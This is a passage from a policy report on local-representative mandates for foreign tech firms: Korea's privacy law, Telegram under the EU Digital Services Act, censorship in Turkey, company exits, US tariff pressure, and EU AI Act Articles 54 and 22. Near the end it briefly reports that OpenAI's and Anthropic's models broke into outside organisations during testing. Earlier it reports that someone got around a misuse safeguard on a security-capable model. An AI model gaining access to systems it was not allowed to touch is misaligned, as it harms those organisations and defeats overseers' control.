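On 25 September 2025 the commission recommended that the 16 companies switch to their subsidiaries as representatives, and they had until 2 April 2026 to do so. OpenAI updated its Korean privacy policy on 1 April. Son, who reported the change for DigitalToday, quotes a commission official confirming that OpenAI had named its representative. It is unclear how many of the other 15 met the deadline.

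OpenAI's timing is good evidence that the deadline caused the switch. The threat of a fine probably wasn't the reason, because the maximum for failing to name a representative is only 20 million won, roughly $14,000. OpenAI had better reasons to stay on good terms with the government. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with the science ministry covering AI in public services and data centres, and by the time Son's report appeared it was also discussing work on cybersecurity.

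So far, the only visible result is a new name in OpenAI's privacy policy. There is no public evidence that the commission now gets faster or fuller answers from OpenAI, or that OpenAI treats Koreans' data differently. The commission could check whether answers come faster by comparing companies' response times before and after they changed representatives.

A subsidiary is likely to be more useful than a law firm, because it has staff, revenue and usually some contact with the people who run the service. But it may have no more power over the service, as X's Brazilian subsidiary told the Supreme Court. A Korean science ministry official similarly told 이 that what matters under the separate AI Basic Act is who actually operates the service.

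The amendment still lets a company with no Korean subsidiary hire a law firm as its representative, so the rule is strictest for companies that have already invested in the country. This gives a company undecided about opening an office in Seoul a small reason not to.

### Telegram's address in Brussels

Telegram is a useful test of the Digital Services Act because it has no office in the EU and a long record of ignoring governments. In May 2024 it chose a representative in Belgium, according to Euronews (2024). That choice put it under the supervision of the Belgian telecoms regulator, BIPT, as European Commission vice-president Virkkunen (2025) confirmed to the European Parliament. The Commission takes the lead only for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Telegram claimed to have 41 million.

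Telegram's representative is a firm called European Digital Services Representative. Telegram's *User guidance for the EU Digital Services Act* tells authorities that they can obtain "the necessary contact details" from the firm, which accepts requests in English and French. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give their representatives the power to do more than relay messages, which is all the guidance suggests the firm does.

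BIPT has nevertheless gotten content removed. In 2024 Estonia's regulator ordered Telegram to take down Russian channels that the EU had banned. Telegram did not respond at first but removed the channels after BIPT contacted it, according to BIPT's *Annual activity report on the application of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065*. In another case, Telegram users had published lists of female students in the Netherlands with private information about them, including ratings of their sexual performance. The students had reported the lists to Telegram without success, but the lists were removed after BIPT contacted the platform several times.

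These are real benefits to the people affected. They also show what a local regulator can add, because Telegram had ignored both the students and the Estonian authority. But in each case BIPT asked Telegram to remove particular material, and Telegram gives up almost nothing by doing that.

BIPT has achieved less in its work on how Telegram runs its service. BIPT's *Annual Activity Report on the application of the Digital Services Act* describes three complaints against Telegram in 2025. Two alleged that Telegram had no working system for users to report illegal content. The third concerned its duties to explain its moderation decisions and let users challenge them. BIPT asked Telegram for information about all three, and it had not finished analysing the third by the end of the year. It reported no fine and no finding that Telegram had broken the law.

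Some of the delay was Belgium's fault. BIPT did not formally become the country's coordinator for the Digital Services Act until January 2025, almost a year after the law began to apply in full. Other countries' regulators also sent it incomplete files. They referred 19 cases in 2025, and BIPT closed seven of them because it lacked the necessary information.

Telegram appears to be much more responsive to orders about terrorist content, which a separate EU regulation covers. Platforms have one hour to remove the material, and BIPT can fine them up to 4% of worldwide turnover. *Belgian watchdog checking Telegram for EU anti-terror compliance* (Kroet, 2025) reports that other EU countries notified BIPT of 454 such orders against Telegram in 2024. Telegram told Kroet that it handles these requests within an hour and had removed 549 items that year. Germany's federal police give some independent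 support for this. According to heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office*, they say that even Telegram follows their removal requests, and that all providers together failed to carry out only 0.8% of the orders issued in 2025.

One-off removals can also leave a wider problem unsolved. Telegram began restricting sanctioned Russian channels across the EU in December 2024, but Science Feedback's *Telegram takes unprecedented step in blocking Russian media channels* found that it had not blocked them completely. CEDEM's *A Digital Resilience Gap* (2025), a Ukrainian study that used Poland as its example, examined how the channels' content was still getting around the restrictions ten months later.

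Even the successes are hard to credit to the representative, because French police arrested Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, near Paris in August 2024, and the arrest may have made Telegram more willing to answer BIPT. By its own count, Telegram answered four French requests for user data in the first quarter of that year and six in the second, when it chose its Belgian representative. It answered 210 in the third and 673 in the fourth. These requests came mostly from criminal investigators, and a representative under the Digital Services Act does not handle such requests, so the appointment was unlikely to cause a jump in the second quarter. But the figures do show how quickly Telegram could cooperate once its chief executive was at risk.

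Regulators elsewhere have taken tougher action against Telegram without going through a representative. Ofcom's *Investigation into the provider of Telegram* (2026) announced a formal British inquiry into whether the platform does enough about child sexual abuse material. It names Telegram Messenger Inc., the company the Bonn court thought Germany should have pursued. In July 2026 Australia's online safety regulator took Telegram to court for allegedly failing to remove terrorist material, with a maximum penalty of AU$54.6 million ($38 million), according to eNCA's *Australian regulator says Telegram breached online safety law* (2026). Britain and Australia may struggle to collect any fine. But Belgium has not so far fined Telegram even though the company has a representative in Brussels, which suggests that a regulator's staff and determination matter at least as much as a local representative.

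### What separates a useful representative from a nominal one

Four features make a representative more likely to get an answer or a decision for the regulator, rather than just forward the regulator's letters.

The representative should be able to commit the company, or at least be able to reach, within a fixed time, someone who can. This authority probably matters most, because companies seem most reluctant to grant it. A Korean official told Son that foreign AI developers were still working out how much authority to give their representatives under the AI Basic Act. The official said the developers worried less about the penalties than about how complying with Korean law would affect their contracts and their position under international law. They would have little reason to worry about this if their representatives only passed on messages.

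Anyone can check whether a post has disappeared, but regulators need internal records to find out whether Telegram really has fewer than 45 million EU users or what happens to users' complaints. A representative without access to those records can only pass on the company's own account. Korea's data law requires representatives to supply documents, and naming a subsidiary as the representative should make that easier if the subsidiary can get them from headquarters.

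If X had named a responsible person with a working telephone number, the Brazilian court would not have had to search for the company's new representative. Anthropic's Korean filing under the AI Basic Act names its subsidiary and a legal executive at its headquarters, which connects the local address to someone with influence in the company. A bill that Korean lawmakers introduced in May 2026 would require companies to designate staff for the role, keep a permanent line of contact and report any change of representative.

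**Liability.** Someone has to be liable if the representative fails to do its job. European laws have experimented with holding the representative liable, which discourages firms from taking the work. Korea's data law instead treats a representative's breach of its duties as the foreign company's own. The company has the money and the power to fix the problem, but the regulator still has to be able to collect from it.

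Liability, authority, a named executive and access to documents are each much less useful without the others. A representative who is liable but has no authority is punished for decisions somebody else made. If a named executive has no access to documents, they can only promise to ask headquarters. Regulators could test a representative before they need its help, for example by asking for a specific internal record and timing the reply.

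### Obedience can serve censorship

A government that wants to silence its critics would also want its representatives to have all four features. In its statement *Turkey*, the free speech group ARTICLE 19 objected to Twitter's 2021 decision, saying that companies were "making themselves an instrument of state censorship".

Events in 2025 gave that objection a good deal of support. On 19 March, Turkish police detained Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, whom the main opposition party was about to name as its presidential candidate. Social media was slow in Istanbul for the next 42 hours. As protests grew, the authorities ordered platforms to block accounts belonging to journalists, students and women's groups. The Turkish group İFÖD counted 471 blocked X accounts in less than four weeks, with 17.2 million followers between them, though some had fewer than ten. In May, X also restricted İmamoğlu's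 Turkish-language account, which had 9.7 million followers, but the company published the court order and promised to challenge it.

If X reports these removals as it has reported others, each one will raise its compliance rate. A refusal would lower the rate, even if the order was unlawful. Meta says it took no action on several court orders about the protests, and it reportedly paid a substantial fine as a result. Judged by removal rates, Meta behaved worse than X.

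Requests for user data have the same problem. Turkish Minute's *Turkey leads the world in Twitter censorship* reports that Turkey sent Twitter 347 of them between 2012 and 2020 and that Twitter complied with none. A prosecutor investigating a fraud would call that a failure of accountability, while a journalist writing under a false name would be grateful for it.

Accountability requires the company to explain its actions and correct any that broke the law, and the government to defend its orders before an independent court. Human Rights Watch and the other groups asked platforms to insist on written orders with reasons, tell affected users, publish the orders and contest those that restrict protected speech. A representative with real authority would be well placed to do all of this because it receives the orders.

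Turkey's law requires platforms to publish a report every six months. But Kieran Maynard notes that X's reports under that law cover only complaints from individuals and leave out orders from the authorities. X's worldwide report counts those orders but does not show what the government wanted removed or which orders X contested.

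## Company exits and pressure from home governments

After X closed its Brazilian office and Google's Russian subsidiary went bankrupt, X and Google kept serving users in those countries from abroad. Other companies have withdrawn their services, usually because of heavier duties, such as checking users' ages or recording customers' identities, rather than the requirement to name a local representative, which costs little. A company can also stay and seek help from its home government. Since 2025, the United States has been willing to threaten tariffs and sanctions over foreign rules for its technology firms.

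### News sites that shut out Europe

The *Chicago Tribune* and the *Los Angeles Times* both blocked European readers when the GDPR took effect in May 2018. So did Lee Enterprises, which owned dozens of local papers and said Europeans made up a negligible share of its traffic. That August, Joseph O'Connor, a British archivist, counted more than 1,000 American news sites still unavailable in Europe, including about a third of the hundred largest newspapers.

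The publishers left without making any public threat beforehand, and the duty to appoint a representative was probably one of their smaller concerns. News pages loaded dozens of advertising trackers, and under the GDPR a publisher needed a legal basis for that tracking, usually the reader's consent. *USA Today* stayed by giving Europeans a version without the trackers. One web developer found that the page shrank from 5.2 megabytes to about half a megabyte.

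Suppose a newspaper in Iowa earns $30,000 a year from European readers. It could afford $2,000 for a representative, but not $50,000 to rebuild its advertising system. Blocking European readers would be the sensible choice, even without a threat from a regulator. The papers that blocked Europeans did stop collecting their data, so the law achieved something, but those readers lost access to the news.

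### VPN providers and India

In April 2022 India's computer emergency agency, CERT-In, ordered VPN providers to record their customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and reasons for using the service, and to keep the records for five years. The order conflicted with a central selling point of many providers, which advertise that they keep no such records. Some had built their servers to store nothing on disk.

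Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior technology minister, said in May that providers unwilling to keep the records would have to pull out. ExpressVPN removed its Indian servers in early June, and Surfshark and NordVPN soon did the same. The order also required companies to name a contact point for the agency, but none of the three gave that as a reason for leaving.

The companies' exit from India was only partial. Customers there could still subscribe and get Indian internet addresses through servers in places such as Singapore. CERT-In maintained that its order covered foreign providers with Indian customers even if their equipment was abroad, but the companies no longer had machines in India for the police to seize.

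India turned to the app stores instead. Around the start of 2025, Apple and Google removed several VPN apps, including one from Cloudflare, from their Indian stores on government orders. A VPN provider can quickly move its servers to Singapore, but it still depends on Apple and Google to reach people's phones, and both American companies do a great deal of business in India.

### Pakistan's office rule

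Pakistan is the only one of the four cases in which local presence was central. Rules that became public in February 2020 required social media companies to open a permanent office in Islamabad, name a local contact and store data in the country. The companies also had to remove content within 24 hours of an order and hand over users' data in decrypted form.

The Asia Internet Coalition, whose members include Google, Facebook and Twitter, wrote to Prime Minister Imran Khan that the rules would make it extremely difficult for its members to keep serving Pakistan. No company named a date or promised to leave, though newspapers reported the letter as a threat to do so. The government suspended the rules and held consultations, then issued a new version in November that kept the demands for an office and local data. The coalition repeated its warning.

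None of the large platforms left. In 2021 Pakistan revised the rules again and asked companies to open an office only when feasible, but it still wanted compliance staff in the country and kept its powers to order content removed. Google registered with Pakistan's companies regulator in late 2022. The companies' warning that they might leave therefore seems to have led to a softer rule on offices. The warning was credible partly because the companies acted together. If Google, Facebook and Twitter had all left at once, Pakistanis would have had few alternatives, and the government would have taken much of the blame.

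### Imgur and Britain

Imgur, an American image-sharing site, blocked British users on 30 September 2025. The UK's data protection regulator had been investigating how the site handled children's data, and three weeks earlier had told Imgur's owner, MediaLab, that it planned to impose a fine. Imgur images embedded on other websites also disappeared for British readers.

Many users blamed Imgur's withdrawal on the Online Safety Act, Britain's law on harmful online content. Ofcom, which enforces it, said it had taken no action that caused the withdrawal. Imgur's legal trouble was over children's privacy, and complying would probably have meant finding out which users were children. Britain's version of the GDPR also requires foreign companies to name a representative, but that requirement played no visible part in the dispute.

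The case continued after Imgur left Britain. The regulator said a company could not escape responsibility for past breaches by withdrawing, and in February 2026 it fined MediaLab about £250,000. Britain could still punish Imgur's past conduct, but it could no longer improve how the site treated British children, except by keeping them off it.

In these four disputes, the companies that left did so over duties that would have changed their product. In the only dispute that was mainly about offices, the companies stayed. This suggests that a government can require a local representative without losing many companies, as long as it doesn't attach much heavier duties to the requirement.

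### Tariffs

In February 2025 President Trump told his officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes, fines or regulations burdened American companies. In August he also threatened to restrict exports of American chips, which most countries need to run AI systems. These threats targeted taxes, competition law and content rules much more than requirements to appoint local representatives.

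Canada gave in to US pressure fastest. It had passed a 3% tax on large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. Trump broke off trade talks on 27 June, and Canada dropped the tax two days later, almost certainly in response. Canada sends about three quarters of its exports to the United States, so it had far more at stake than the tax would have raised.

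The EU gave up less. On 1 September 2025 its trade commissioner delayed a competition fine against Google, reportedly for fear of American retaliation, but the Commission announced the €2.95 billion fine four days later. In December it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. The US then denied visas to Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed that act, and to four campaigners against online hate and disinformation. The Commission opened another case against X in January. American pressure may still have reduced or delayed some fines, but outsiders have no good way to measure that.

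In a joint fact sheet with the United States dated 14 November 2025, part of a wider deal on tariffs and investment, South Korea committed to ensure that US companies do not face discrimination or "unnecessary barriers" in its digital laws, including those on network usage fees and online platforms. It also promised to make it easier to transfer data abroad. The fact sheet does not mention local representatives.

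The older US-Korea free trade agreement, in force since 2012, bears more directly on representative mandates. It forbids either country to require the other's service suppliers to set up a representative office or be resident as a condition of supplying a service across the border. Requiring a developer to hire a law firm in Seoul arguably does neither. Requiring every foreign developer to open a subsidiary would be much harder to defend. Korea's amended data law avoids most of this problem because it requires companies to name a subsidiary as their representative only if they already have one.

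The fact sheet doesn't seem to have weakened that law. After the deal, the privacy commission kept its April 2026 deadline for switching to subsidiaries, and OpenAI met it. The pressure more likely affected bills that Korea had not yet passed, particularly a long-delayed one on dominant platforms that American officials had criticised for years.

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers Trump had used for many of his tariffs did not authorise them. His administration could still impose tariffs under other trade laws, but several of those require an investigation first. This made it harder to repeat a threat like the one to Canada, which worked in two days.

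### Sanctions on Alexandre de Moraes

On 30 July 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Alexandre de Moraes, the Brazilian judge who had suspended X and Rumble. It used the Global Magnitsky programme, which is meant for people responsible for serious human rights abuses or corruption, and accused Moraes of censorship and arbitrary detention. The sanctions froze any property he had in the United States and barred Americans from doing business with him. The same day Trump raised tariffs on many Brazilian goods to 50%, citing Brazil's orders to American platforms and its prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro, a Trump ally.

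The sanctions meant that Brazil's banks risked losing the access they needed to American banks and card networks if they served Moraes. Dropping him could bring legal trouble in Brazil, because another Supreme Court judge, Flávio Dino, ruled in August that foreign orders have no automatic effect there. The US could not reach Moraes directly, so it put pressure on the businesses he relied on, which is roughly what host states do to foreign platforms.

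Moraes carried on, and in September he voted with the majority of the panel that sentenced Bolsonaro to more than 27 years in prison for plotting a coup. That month the US extended the sanctions to Moraes's wife. Rumble stayed banned. In November, while Americans were complaining about grocery prices, Trump exempted coffee, beef and other foods from the extra tariffs. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on the couple on 12 December. Relations between Trump and President Lula had improved by then, but Brazil had not reversed its orders to the platforms.

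Canada and Brazil responded so differently partly because Trump was asking them for different things. Canada's finance minister could drop a tax over a weekend, but Brazil's government could not order its Supreme Court to acquit Bolsonaro. Lula's popularity also rose when he opposed the tariffs, and Brazil sells a much smaller share of what it produces to the United States than Canada does.

### 4chan sues Ofcom

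4chan is an anonymous American message board with no office or staff in Britain. Ofcom demanded its assessment of the risk that users would encounter illegal content, which the Online Safety Act requires. 4chan did not reply, and on 27 August 2025 it and Kiwi Farms, another American forum, sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington, D.C.

They argued that the demands violated the American constitution's protection of free speech, and that Ofcom had served them improperly, by e-mail instead of through the channels set out in treaties. They asked the court to declare the demands unenforceable in the United States. Ofcom claimed sovereign immunity, which generally protects foreign governments and their agencies from lawsuits.

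In February 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to block Moraes's orders against Rumble, because he had not served them under the Hague convention and nobody had tried to enforce them in America. In her view, Rumble did not yet have to obey them. If Rumble had had a representative in Brazil, it might not have been able to argue that the orders were improperly served. The Online Safety Act does not generally require companies to appoint a representative, so Ofcom had nobody in London to whom it could deliver its papers for 4chan.

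4chan's lawsuit did not stop Ofcom's enforcement. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the site £20,000 for ignoring its requests, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. In March 2026 it added £520,000, mostly because 4chan had no age checks. 4chan refused to pay, and American courts would almost certainly have declined to collect the money even without the lawsuit. Ofcom has a stronger option, which is to ask an English court to make network operators block the site, and a ruling in Washington would not affect that.

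### The American order of June 2026

In all of these disputes, a foreign government wanted something from an American company and the US government resisted. On 12 June 2026, however, the US government itself issued an export control that barred foreigners from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations because it was good at finding security flaws in software. Fable 5 was a version for the public with the dangerous abilities restricted.

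According to Anthropic, officials believed that someone had found a way around a safeguard against misusing the model to find security holes. *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government feared a group linked to China had gained access. Anthropic complied by suspending both models for all users, including Americans (이, 2026, *앤트로픽, 한국 법인 본격 가동*). It presumably had no quick way to tell which customers were foreign.

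Several Korean organisations, including Samsung Electronics, SK Telecom and a public body, the Korea Internet & Security Agency, had gained access to Mythos only days earlier. They lost access before they had used it much. The science ministry said it was checking the facts and discussing a response with the Office of National Security.

Anthropic opened its Seoul office on 17 June, during the suspension. Tom Brown, a co-founder, was supposed to attend, but the company had sent him and other senior technical staff to Washington to negotiate. Chris Ciauri, who runs its international business, told reporters in Seoul that the flaw was minor, that other public models had it too, and that he was confident of a solution within days. South Korea thus had a real subsidiary with a local head who answered questions in person, but neither he nor Ciauri could turn the models back on.

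The suspension lasted at least five days and was over by 31 August. That day Ha Jung-woo, the new vice chairman of South Korea's presidential council on AI, warned that such controls could return at any time. Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, quotes him saying that unequal access to leading models "could cause gaps in national capabilities". Ha wanted South Korea to keep its own capacity to build frontier models, but also called for a review of whether the government's existing programme could still narrow the gap.

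Others thought South Korea should bargain. Lim Jong-in, a professor of cybersecurity at Korea University, pointed out that no advanced model runs without semiconductors and urged the government to use the country's strength in chipmaking to secure access to such models. He expected that replacing the leading foreign models with Korean ones would be extremely difficult. Chips give South Korea more leverage than any representative mandate could, but withholding them would hurt Samsung and SK hynix, two of the country's most important companies.

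The order had nothing to do with Korean regulation, but it weakens the threat behind a representative mandate. Turkey could threaten to slow down Twitter because the government could manage without it. Relative to population, Koreans use Anthropic's models about 3.5 times as much as the world average, by the company's figures, and the state's own internet security agency wanted the most powerful model. As the developer knows, a government in that position would harm its own defences by blocking the product.

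### Would an AI law cost Britain its access?

Britain's dependence on American models has made its government cautious about regulating them. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law to slow or regulate frontier AI, saying it was "not as easy" as to "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also opposed making independent tests before release a legal duty. He worried about what would happen if Britain took such a step and, "as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He added that no single country could pass such a law alone.

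Reynolds's warning covers two kinds of access that Britain could lose separately: the ability of British people and businesses to buy the product, and the UK AI Security Institute's access to models before their release. According to Constantin, officials fear that the institute could lose this early access because of a new regulator. That loss is more plausible, because the institute has early access only under voluntary agreements, as the journalist Paul Sandle explains, and a developer gives up no sales by ending one.

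But Britain had already lost some access without passing any law. In July Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, told ministers that the United States had delayed Britain's access to advanced models "in recent weeks" (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). The technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied with a plan to build bargaining power by securing enough foreign chips, buying from more suppliers and developing British technology in selected areas. In September Anthropic did not offer the institute its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) adds that officials suspected the US government now had a say in such decisions.

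These episodes show that access is fragile, as Reynolds fears, and that staying friendly and unregulated does not secure it. The MPs who want legislation emphasise the second point. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, warned that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to models before release nor disclosure of incidents. It listed the lack of legal powers to inspect models, and to restrict or halt their deployment, among ten gaps in the British system. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had complained in September, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), that no single body coordinates the regulation of AI.

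Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. This is the market sovereignty argument that Svantesson made about online services generally. If a developer had to let the institute test a model before selling it in Britain, it would lose British customers by refusing, whereas today it loses almost nothing. The argument works for commercial models, but not for a model that a company keeps for its own use or gives only to American agencies, and it fails if the US government forbids the sale. The committee concedes that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction.

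Ministers have also been somewhat inconsistent. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes the government's proposal to give itself broad powers over AI companies anywhere in the world. A week before Reynolds spoke, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies. He wants to pursue this through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Agreement among many governments would make it harder for a developer to punish any one of them, but the G20 also includes the United States.

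No frontier developer appears to have said publicly that it would leave Britain, or end the institute's access, if Parliament passed an AI law, and Reynolds named none. Burnham had spoken directly to the leading companies, including Anthropic. In Byrne's transcript, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), he said some people in the industry had instead told him that "intervention is needed" because development was accelerating without guardrails. They may have meant international rules rather than a British statute, and a company might say something different in private once it had read a bill.

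The closest precedent is from the EU. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply with the planned AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave, and OpenAI has since expanded there. Meta did withhold its next models for images and text from the EU, saying in July 2024 that European regulation was too unpredictable. Its main complaint was about data protection law and the use of Europeans' posts for training. Meta continued to offer Facebook and Instagram in Europe throughout and to earn advertising revenue from them. A developer that disliked a British law could similarly hold back its newest model for a few months while continuing to sell older ones.

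## Representative duties in AI law and who has complied

The EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act both require foreign AI developers to name a local representative who can supply evidence about safety. The European Commission can fine a developer 3% of its worldwide turnover or take its model off the market, while South Korea can fine it only about $14,000 for failing to name a representative. By August 2026 Anthropic was the only foreign company that had completed the Korean procedure. Compliance is harder to observe in Europe because the AI Act does not require developers to publish their representative's name.

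### What Article 54 requires

Article 54 of the AI Act requires developers established outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, by written mandate, before putting a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. General-purpose models are those that can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products.

Suppose a developer in Seattle wants to sell a new model to European businesses and hires a firm in Vienna as its representative. The Viennese firm has to:

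1. check that the developer has written the required technical documentation and met its other obligations under the act;
2. keep a copy of the documentation, and the developer's contact details, for ten years after the model goes on the market;
3. give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, the information it needs to judge compliance, if it makes a reasoned request;
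4. cooperate with the AI Office and national authorities in any action they take over the model, including when another company has built it into a product;
5. resign if it has reason to think the developer is breaking the act, and immediately tell the AI Office why.

The developer must enable the firm to do all this. The authorities may also address the firm "in addition to or instead of" the developer. The High Court in London interpreted that phrase in the Rondon case.

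Checking the developer's compliance is the most demanding of these tasks. Every developer that needs a representative under Article 54 must document its model, give information to the companies that build on it, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", the act's category for the most capable models, the developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Friedl, who co-wrote a commentary on the act for the law firm Taylor Wessing, points out that verifying compliance can require access to a wide range of internal documents.

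Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a representative to check the developer's work, which the GDPR does not, but it doesn't specify how thorough the check must be. A law firm acting as representative could study the developer's test results or only confirm that they exist. Few law firms employ anyone who could judge the quality of a test for dangerous cyber skills.

The duty to resign is also new compared with the GDPR. A resignation would alert the AI Office to a problem it might not have known about, and the developer would need a new representative to stay within the law. Resignations will probably be rare, because the representative would lose the developer's fee and might frighten its other clients. A subsidiary acting as representative is in an even weaker position, because its parent can replace its directors. A resignation would also leave the AI Office without a local contact just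 as it starts to need one.

### The exemption for open models

A developer does not need a representative if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's trained parameters and information about its architecture and use. This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation as having systemic risk.

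This exemption matters most for Chinese developers, which make the best open-weight models. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), and that the model uses 37 billion parameters to process each one. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

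That is about a third of the threshold. The developer of a similar model under a qualifying licence would therefore not need a representative in Europe, even if millions of Europeans used the model, unless the Commission designated it. Newer Chinese models may well exceed the threshold, since developers tend to use more computing power with each generation.

### High-risk systems

Article 22 separately requires foreign providers of "high-risk" AI systems to appoint a representative. These systems include software for sensitive uses such as hiring and education, and AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices. An Israeli company that sells software for ranking job applicants would need a representative even if it had never trained a general-purpose model.

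According to Friedl, the tasks are largely the same as under Article 54, but with more paperwork from product safety law. The representative must check that the provider has assessed the system against the act's requirements and signed a declaration that it complies. For some systems, it must also make sure the entry in an EU database is correct. If it resigns, it informs the national market surveillance authority. A European importer must check that the provider has a representative before bringing the system in, which gives the provider a commercial reason to appoint one.

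None of this applies yet. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says that a recent package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, postponed the main high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendments did not change the rules for general-purpose models.

### Who can be fined, and for what

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the Commission's powers article by article.

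| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it |
| 93 | Order a developer to comply or reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also fine a developer that gives false or incomplete answers or refuses access to a model. Before the Commission issues an order under Article 93, it normally holds a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

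Friedl argues that representatives can be fined too, because the act's general clause on penalties, Article 99(4)(b), lists them. This seems right for high-risk systems but doubtful for general-purpose models, because the clause refers to representatives' duties under Article 22, not Article 54. Article 101, which covers general-purpose models, provides for fines on the developers. A court that followed the reasoning in Rondon would expect lawmakers to spell out any harsher liability, as the EU did in its regulation on medical devices, which makes a foreign manufacturer's representative jointly liable for defective products. The AI Act has no similar clause.

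A representative under Article 54 therefore seems to risk little of its own money, which should make the job easy to fill. The developer risks much more by appointing nobody. Friedl notes that the authorities can both fine a developer that has no representative and restrict its model. The e-Evidence Directive, by contrast, rules out even a temporary ban on a service. The AI Act backs its representative mandate with the threat of losing access to the market, which seems to have persuaded platforms in Turkey and Brazil to comply.

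The Commission would still have to show that taking a model away from millions of users was a proportionate response to a developer's failure to appoint a representative. It is much more likely to recall a model, or threaten to, because the model is dangerous.

### Who represents the developers in Europe?

A representative has to give the AI Office a copy of its mandate only if the office asks. The office can therefore find out who has complied, but nobody can repeat DataRep's method of counting names in privacy notices. Some developers have hired outside firms. Andreas Mätzler, whose company Prighter sells representation, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the company represents providers of general-purpose models. He does not name them.

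OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could instead give the mandate to their Irish subsidiaries. Having a subsidiary does not by itself remove the duty, because Article 54 depends on where the provider is established, and the provider is usually the American company that trains the model and puts it on the market. A subsidiary should also be more useful to the AI Office than a law firm, for the reasons that led South Korea to change its privacy law.

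Signing voluntary codes is a rough guide to which developers intend to cooperate. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral among the signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. About 190 organisations have signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. Zhang Ying (2026), writing on the Chinese business site Huxiu, found no Chinese model developer among them and named only one Chinese-owned company, the computer maker Lenovo.

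This is weak evidence about representatives, because a company can appoint one without signing anything. Zhang thinks signing might lead Beijing to restrict the export of Chinese developers' most advanced models, while not signing means higher compliance costs in Europe. European companies are using more Chinese models, and Siemens has built Alibaba's Qwen into some of its industrial software. If the Commission restricted such a model because its developer had no representative, European businesses would have to replace it.

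### The AI Office's first requests

The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" the AI Office's first tool of choice and keeps formal powers for cases where the dialogues are not enough. It had held such dialogues for a year before it could compel anyone to answer.

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the office sent its first formal requests for information. They were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, who observed the process while acting as a representative, describes them as less simple than that. The requests showed that the office expected developers to have worked out whether their models fell under the act, prepared their documents and appointed a representative. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions.

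Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received information requests. The Commission did not name them. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that some developers of the most advanced models were among the recipients. She wanted to know how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release.

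Other questions concerned copyright. The Commission wrote to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request and then fine it for failing to reply. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the letters as a step before a possible formal investigation.

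Several AI developers had serious security incidents that summer. In July OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into a popular platform for programmers during testing, and Anthropic said its models had gained access to three outside organisations. On 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

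Yet the August requests went mainly to companies that were not already talking informally to the AI Office, according to Cornelißen. The Commission would not say at the time whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received any, but both had received requests by mid-October. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the office wrote to both companies after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

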